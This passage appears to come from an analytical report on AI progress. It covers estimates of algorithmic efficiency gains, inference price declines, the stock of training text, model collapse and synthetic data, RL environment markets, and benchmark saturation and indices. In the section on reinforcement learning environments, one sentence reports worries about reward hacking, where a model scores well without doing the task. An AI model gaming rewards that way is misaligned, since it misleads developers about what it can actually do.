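Regressions estimate the total efficiency gain but don't identify the inventions behind it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that total by measuring the effects of individual innovations. They ran ablations, training small models with and without a given innovation, such as a better way of encoding word order, and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

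Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7×, but the gains overlapped, and a modern model measured only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Three other improvements were too hard to test, so the team used estimates from the literature: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token; 3× for better datasets; and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to 76×, far below 22,000×.

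Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the training runs. The Transformer, which replaced the LSTM, has an advantage that grows with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 on their adjusted scale, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. So the gain from an innovation is a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) operations to match the old one with C. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−p) under the old method and as C^(−q) under the new one, f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q).

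A corrected scaling law had a similar effect. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

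352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (corrected scaling) × 2.6 (all other innovations) ≈ 3,400.

This is 2.1× a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

Measured efficiency can keep rising even when nobody invents anything, because a newer architecture's advantage over an older one can grow with training compute. If developers keep enlarging their training runs as they have in the past, a mixture-of-experts Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1× a year, which implies that the advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as training compute raised to the power 0.35. If compute grew only 2.5× a year, as chip sales have recently, that advantage would grow about 37% a year.

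This depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and as Ho points out in an Epoch AI essay, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the target. More careful tuning of large LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

The study included no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) ran some in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12. Replacing the GPT-2 recipe with the OLMo 2 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

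Changing both gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is barely more than the better data achieved alone, and far less than the 44× (12 × 3.7) expected if the two gains were independent. The gains seem to overlap, as they did in the ablations, though noisy scores and extrapolation may explain some of the shortfall. Patel and Han expect large models to benefit less from careful filtering, because they can absorb mediocre text. Large models probably benefit more from improved designs, many of which mainly keep very large runs from breaking down. The 1.57× estimate may therefore be too low for frontier models.

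### What a fixed capability costs to use

Efficiency also matters after training, whenever someone runs a model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated it from the prices that companies charge:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(y / (1 − y)) + β₂t,

where y is a model's score on a benchmark, t is time and β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score. The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive if it writes ten times as many tokens. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell 5× to 10× a year among the models that offered the best value. The programming result rests on only 19 models and is statistically compatible with no change.

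Thinner profit margins and cheaper chips explain part of the fall. To exclude the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies compete to offer. They then divided by the drop in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with the 8.4-month halving time for pretraining and concludes that the two kinds of measurement agree.

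Rates vary widely around the average. Before any correction, prices on the science test fell 1.7× a year for the lowest-scoring group of models and 31× for the highest. Price per token has fallen even faster (OpenAI has suggested 40× a year), but that measure doesn't account for answers getting longer. The cost of running a benchmark on then-current models stayed flat or rose, as developers moved to bigger models that reason for longer.

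### Catching up

Training a model from scratch to a fixed level of capability also takes less compute each year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated the rate using a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median estimate was that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year (1.21 orders of magnitude). An average weighted by Scher's judgement of the thresholds gave a factor of 57 (1.76 orders of magnitude).

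Rates for individual thresholds ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The series with the highest rate began with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with an estimated tenth or so of that compute. Algorithms clearly did not become ten times better in that week. A commenter on the post suspected that a few such wasteful models accounted for the whole result. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B and got 44× for the weighted average and the same 16× for the median. The commenter withdrew the claim but still preferred the median, which seems right given how much one model can move the average.

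Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. But the newer model cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, which offset some of the savings in training. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

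Developers who reach a level of capability later have advantages over the first to reach it. They know that it is possible, and often roughly how. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but doesn't necessarily help anyone exceed them.

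### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Data from | Gain per year | Better data, RL, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Score on easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | Public data only |
| Gundlach and colleagues, ablations | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | Data |
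| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Benchmark score, cost of use | 2024–2025 | 3× | All |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | 3.5× | All, as far as they spread across the field |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined capability | To 2025 | 6× | Data and some RL |
| Scher | Index score, cheapest model | 2023–2025 | 16–57× | All |

The low estimates come from small, controlled experiments that leave out the methods behind many recent gains. The highest come from tracking the most efficient later model to match each level of capability, which also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated.

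The estimated rate also depends on the period studied. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the step to reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. Spread over the eleven years of the 2024 study, a single gain of that size would multiply the annual rate by 1.2. Over two years, it would multiply the rate by 3.2, enough to raise 3× a year to nearly 10×. Ho's best guess for all stages of training, in the Epoch AI essay, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

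The right rate to use depends on the purpose. A rate of 3× to 10× a year seems reasonable for forecasting the best models, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. A faster rate, probably above 10× a year, is appropriate for estimating how soon a developer with a small budget can reproduce what only the leaders can do today.

### Is it progress in algorithms?

Several of the central estimates are close to 3×, which Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is mostly a coincidence. According to Byrnes, the 2024 regression repeatedly measures the Transformer's advantage at larger and larger scales, while falling prices mostly reflect distillation from ever better frontier models. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected scaling law, improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

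Byrnes also disputes a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year. That rate would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes finds this impossible to believe and suspects that the estimate double-counts some gains. For example, a company might run its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buy more and drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company sees a 1.5× gain from software, but an outsider who multiplies the number of chips by 60% has already counted that gain as hardware.

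As a check, Byrnes uses Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600× in seven years. Byrnes roughly divides this into factors of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, the improvement is 100×, or 1.9× a year. Learning algorithms alone account for 1.26× a year.

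Ho mostly accepts the point about scale. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. But Ho notes that capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can. Beren Millidge makes the broader case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Byrnes agrees that data matters a great deal. If so, much of the measured gain is real but should be credited to data rather than algorithms. That distinction hardly matters for predicting the next model unless good data runs short.

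Byrnes's limit of 10× since 2018 is more open to dispute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3 with a tenth of the compute, helped by three changes to the design and training method. At face value, that improvement alone would account for nearly all of the 10×. But Llama 3's largest version has a reputation for inefficiency, so comparing against it exaggerates the gain. Byrnes also excludes reinforcement learning as an improvement that efficiency doesn't really capture. That seems too strict, because a small model trained with reinforcement learning can match a larger one trained without it, and one can measure the difference in compute.

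The role of scale matters most if compute growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving too, however good the algorithms became. The paper adds that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might learn to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

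Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the distortion depends on how one measures progress. In an invented example, mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. An analyst who compares models across that whole range with an old baseline will mistake much of the growth in compute for new ideas. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead measure their progress every few months. The scale of training changes little in that time, so their internal figures would contain only a small error of this kind. Davidson wants them to publish the data needed to check this.

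## Training data and its limits

Better data explains much of the recent gain in efficiency, and larger training runs also need more of it. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best model for a given amount of compute C has about 20 training tokens for each weight. Putting N = D / 20 into C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the number of tokens it needs:

D = √(20C / 6).

When compute grows 5× a year, the ideal training set therefore grows by √5, or about 2.2× a year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by only 1.03× a year. Developers will probably run out of new text eventually, though researchers disagree about when and how much it will matter.

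### Growth of training sets

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7× a year, based on records going back to 2010. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated 2.4× from about 80 language models, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.0×. An older analysis, *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes*, found 1.6×. Over five years, these rates compound to about 690×, 80× and 10×. The choice of models probably explains most of the difference, since including small academic datasets affects the trend.

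Comparing two of the largest datasets of their time avoids some of this. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 370 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, an increase of 2.5× a year. More recent figures are scarce. Epoch AI lists a higher figure, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that is over six times its figure for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The 150 trillion figure looks like a calculation from estimated compute, which would count repeated text each time the model trained on it. The usual definition of dataset size, set out by Our World in Data (2026), counts each example once.

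### Estimating the stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of public text written by people in three steps. They began with the part of the web that search engines index:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte.

Researchers estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion pages (95% interval 100 to 1,200 billion) and took a figure of 7,000 bytes per page from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. At about four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which drew each factor from its whole range, gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

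Next they excluded low-quality text. Filtering experiments suggested that developers could use 10–40% of the deduplicated web without much loss of performance. Finally, they accounted for training on the same text several times, which they judged equivalent to having three to five times as much text. With middling values, the result is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

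The estimate leaves out private text. Villalobos and colleagues thought that social platforms and messaging apps each held about a quadrillion tokens, but using that text would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

### When the text runs out

The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4× a year, they would reach 400 trillion after 4.2 years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection, in which the growth of compute limits the growth of data. Their median estimate was that a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use up the stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Training on five times as many tokens per weight with the same compute requires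 √5 times as much text, which moves the median date to 2027.

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that repeating text did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. The stock depends heavily on what developers know how to use, so the current estimate could easily change again.

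Stanford HAI reports that leading researchers have declared the supply of good text already exhausted, which they call "peak data". The estimates above suggest that this is premature for the web as a whole but plausible for the part that anyone can download. Not counting repetition, the usable indexed web holds about 100 trillion tokens, and Qwen3's training set is about a third that size. Common Crawl, which anyone can download, holds 130 trillion tokens before filtering. If 10–40% of them are good enough, 13 to 52 trillion are usable, and Qwen3's training set is already within that range.

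Training runs have also needed less text than the forecast assumed. The formula gives 18 trillion tokens for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer operations than that. If the largest runs grew 5× a year from 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2025, they would reach 5 × 10²⁸ in late 2029.

Developers will run short of text in some languages much earlier. Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content. That share of the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens is under 7 trillion, less than a fifth of Qwen3's training set. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Developers elsewhere are paying for text. Amazon licensed articles from the New York Times in 2025, and TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* describes AI companies ordering between a thousand and a million old books at a time.

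Even without new text, developers could keep improving models for a while by making them larger. Epoch AI estimates that this could provide gains equivalent to up to two orders of magnitude (100-fold) more ordinary scaling before they level off. At 5× a year, 100-fold scaling takes almost three years.

### Reading the same text again

The allowance for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion weights, on datasets that they repeated between once and 1,500 times. One model read 44 billion tokens four times and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted the formula

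D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would work equally well. R* came out at about 15. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes more than 16 times.

The formula is too optimistic when training data is repeated many times. Kim and colleagues found that after enough passes over the same text, a model starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but when they fitted the formula they left out most of the runs in which it happened.

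Kim and colleagues then asked how much a developer with unlimited compute could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens. The best loss they could reach with ordinary methods was 3.75. Weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by keeping the weights small, worked far better at up to 30 times its usual strength. Stronger weight decay lowered the projected loss for an infinitely large model to 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the projection to 3.17, which the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Without any extrapolation, averaging five models of 1.4 billion weights each was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text. The ordinary method already repeated the text, so these gains are in addition to any from repetition.

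They also require far more compute. The five models have 7 billion weights in total, compared with 10 million under the Chinchilla rule, and each is trained on the text about 16 times. This takes roughly ten thousand times the compute of a standard run on the same text. Multiplying a run of 10²⁶ operations by the same ratio gives 10³⁰, about three times the largest run that current trends imply for the end of 2030. A single model with 1.4 billion weights still doubled the value of the text, using about a thousand times the compute of a standard run. The experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, so the claim that the gains persist at larger scales is an extrapolation.

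In an experiment closer to current practice, the team continued training a 3-billion-weight model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests when they answered together, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens. The paper calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But one copy alone scored 35.8%, so much of the advantage came from running eight models at once. Distillation, which trains a single model on an ensemble's output, could preserve some of that advantage while running only one model. In the smaller experiments, it kept 83% of the benefit.

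Later work has tried other ways to get more from the same text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) started from the same 200 million tokens and added 32 machine-written versions of each document. Simple rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text, and documents lengthened with generated reasoning helped as much as having 1.80 times as much. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) proposes a different kind of model, which learns more from each repetition of a text because it fills in hidden parts in varying order.

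### Training on what models write

Model-written text could in principle end the shortage, and developers will encounter a lot of it whether they want to or not. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has written just over half of newly published online articles since January 2025. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in three new web pages. The two figures describe different samples, and detecting AI text is error-prone, but either share is large enough to affect a training set.

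*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on model-generated text can make language models worse. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The first model, trained on the real articles, had a perplexity of 34, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in later generations, which were trained on no real text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in each generation, the damage was minor.

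When models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. If a phrase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a passage, a sample of 10,000 passages will miss it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't easily recover it. Over many generations of models, the text becomes more and more uniform.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories. Loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier stories. Their analysis of a simpler, linear model shows why. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit.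 With accumulation, generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

That answers the worst fear, but the models were tiny, and even the "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a similar experiment with images, error still rose gradually when the data accumulated. Avoiding collapse is also a much weaker result than showing that synthetic text can replace new human text.

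Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this more directly with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights. Training only on web pages that another model had rewritten was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on machine-written textbooks was worse. But a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds originals reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster on large datasets. Generators with more than about 8 billion weights did not reliably produce better text. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the original pages were unfiltered and developers would normally clean them up. The benefits also looked smaller for larger models. Stanford HAI concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining.

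Developers still use synthetic data on a large scale. The data supplier DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of them were rewritten web text. The full training mixture had 20 trillion tokens, so up to 40% of it was synthetic. A growing training set is therefore no longer good evidence that a developer has found more human text.

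### Tasks with automatic checking

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, but it needs a supply of tasks and a way to score the results. The combination of a task and the software in which the model attempts it is called an environment. An environment might be a code repository with hidden tests, or a copy of a shopping website with an order to place.

Companies now build reinforcement learning environments for sale. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 suppliers and puts the price of a cloned website at about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would cost between $2 million and $20 million at that price. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI companies for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Mathematics and programming tasks came first, and demand is now growing for office tasks such as filing reports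 and editing spreadsheets. Interviewees worried about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and about maintaining quality as more people write tasks.

The largest reported figure is the more than $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments in the year from September 2025, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. If Anthropic's spending on compute grew 4× a year to reach $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it totaled about $26 billion over that year, and environments would have cost about 4% as much. Epoch AI had argued in its data forecast that developers would shift money from compute to data if data became the bottleneck. On these figures, they have not yet had to shift much.

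Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should spend more on reinforcement learning tasks. If a model attempts a task 64 times and each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, one training run uses $480 of compute on that task. Five runs use $2,400, all of which is wasted if the task is badly made. Mechanize has an interest in selling such tasks, and $15 per million tokens may well exceed a developer's own cost. Still, it seems right that a good task is worth more when developers use more compute on each one.

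### Why there is no single rate

The supply of data has no common unit. Text is counted in tokens, images individually and environments in tasks, and a token of careful mathematics can be worth many tokens of forum chat. Token counts are almost meaningless for reinforcement learning. In Mechanize's example, one task leads to 32 million tokens of attempts per run, so 400,000 tasks would produce about 13 trillion tokens. That is nearly as many as in a large pretraining set, but they are attempts at the tasks rather than newly found data. Measures of data efficiency don't solve the problem either, because the gain depends on the test and on how much compute the developer uses.

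A shortage of training data will not affect every field equally. In mathematics and programming, developers can generate new problems and check the answers automatically. In law or management, an expert may have to write both the task and the marking guide, and the outcome of a decision can take months to appear. Paying people to write ordinary text in bulk is not a practical solution. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

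How much this slows progress in the harder fields depends on how well skills carry over from fields with checkable answers. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model improved most where answers were easy to verify, which suggests that skills carry over only partly. But the model's successor, o3, could zoom in on a photograph and reason about its details to work out where it was taken, without explicit training on that task. If such transfer is common, each new field may need only a modest number of expert-written tasks. Otherwise, progress in those fields will depend on how quickly developers can hire experts and check their work.

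## Benchmarks, combined indices and training loss

Researchers mainly use benchmarks to test whether extra compute, better methods and more data have made models more capable. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but each can track progress for only a few years, and some recent ones have lasted little more than a year.

### The life of a single test

For several years the standard test of language models was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics and law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) traces how scores rose. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. After that, companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the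 questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and a difference of a point or two between leading models could be noise. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

Saturation makes progress look slower than it is. MMLU scores rose about 15 percentage points a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and under 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, an eightfold slowdown that comes mostly from the ceiling. One can try to correct for this by rescaling each score between the guessing rate and the ceiling,

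adjusted score = (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate),

and then putting it on a logistic scale, ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches out the differences near 0 and 1. But near the ceiling the answer depends on how many questions are faulty. With a ceiling of 95%, GPT-4.1 is 0.64 units ahead of GPT-4. With a ceiling of 92%, it is 1.19 units ahead, almost twice as much.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, went through the same cycle much faster. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which Lee describes as a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% at its release in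 early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. METR's evaluators have a similar problem with programming and research tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming more difficult to measure.

### Contamination and training towards tests

Scores can also mislead well before a test saturates. One cause is contamination, in which the questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a popular test, which raises its score on that test more than its ability elsewhere.

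Such effects distort the measured rate of progress when they grow or shrink over time. If they raised every model's measured ability by the same amount, the rate would not change. They seem likely to grow on an old test, because newer models have had more chances to see its questions.

Contaminated benchmarks can rank models reliably and still give a badly wrong rate of progress. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of AI changes at constant quality, and found that it fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half (e^−0.73 = 0.48). Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of the models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1, but it changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original estimate.

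### Joining tests into one index

Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 because individual tests wear out. The index requires at least four scores per model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. It uses the *Rosetta Stone* equation, with C for a model's ability and D and α for a benchmark's difficulty and slope:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

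Solving for ability gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α for a model with score s. This allows a comparison of two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. In the following invented example, A and B are the models being compared, and M connects their tests.

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 40% |
| M | 73% | 12% |

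Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.2 per point. M's 73% on X then places it 5 points above X's difficulty, and its 12% on Y places it 10 points below Y's, so Y is 15 points harder than X. A is 10 points above X, and B is 2 points below Y, or 13 above X. B is therefore about 3 points more capable than A, although its score is less than half as high. With real data the slopes are also unknown, and the fitting program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores.

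The equation does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value such as 160 has no meaning on its own, but a steeper trend does mean faster progress on this scale.

The index shares the problems of the tests it is made from. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Saturation is also a problem, because a score of 100% would imply infinite ability, so the analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower one. In the example above, where X has a difficulty of 140 if A stands at 150, replacing a perfect score on X with 99% gives an ability of 163,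 while 99.9% gives about 175. A model's other scores would pull the two estimates closer together, but the choice still matters in practice. In 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Soon afterwards, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed out that the new version's results depend on the value used to replace a perfect score.

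A single number also averages over fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A different mix of tests could have reversed their order.

### The acceleration of 2024

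Epoch AI fitted straight lines to two groups of record-setting models. The line for thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14 points a year. The line for ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Reasoning models seem to have brought both an immediate jump in scores and faster growth afterwards.

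Epoch AI found the April 2024 break, where growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, in an earlier analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set records. The analysts tried 5,000 possible dates for a single change in slope, fitted two connected lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest errors. Epoch AI reported a 90% acceleration in its headline, though the second slope is 1.85× the first, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 3.1×.

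The analysts also compared the bend with a single straight line, using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. These favoured the bend by factors of about 14 and 6. When the analysts resampled the data 2,000 times, one measure favoured the bend 90% of the time and the other about 80%. This is decent evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden, because they did not compare the bend with a smoothly accelerating curve.

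The April 2024 date fits poorly with the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration, since the first of them appeared five months later. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending a month before their release. The fitting method may partly explain the early date. The two fitted lines had to meet, so a sudden jump in September would push the estimated bend earlier. Epoch AI's newer lines, which do not have to meet, would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards.

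But the non-reasoning models had also started to improve faster. Their highest score rose 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the next eleven months, to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points a year is therefore an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one. GPT-4's score is very uncertain (its 90% interval is 121 to 130), so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. Still, at least some of the acceleration probably came from changes other than reasoning.

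In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI checked its comparison of eight curves in several ways. The analysts refitted the curves each time they added a model and judged them mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of the three largest developers, the best score available on each day, and straight lines drawn between records, which keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. They also removed individual models or blocks of days to see whether a different curve would perform best.

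The main conclusion, that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predict best, held in all four versions of the data. The comparison slightly favors the separate lines, because the analysts already knew that reasoning models had made a difference when they chose the two groups. The report also cannot isolate what made the difference, because heavier use of RL, more compute at the time of use and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

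WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed one.

Lewis's doubts about measurement, in *General capability*, also apply to the agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon. People design benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do, so both measures could share the same distortion. If they do, their agreement would be weak confirmation. The best response would be a measure that nobody redesigns as models improve.

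Progress since mid-2026 has, if anything, been faster than the reasoning trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The line fitted to models up to June gives 168 for that date, and the new score is at the top of the 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, and one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

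### Training loss as an alternative

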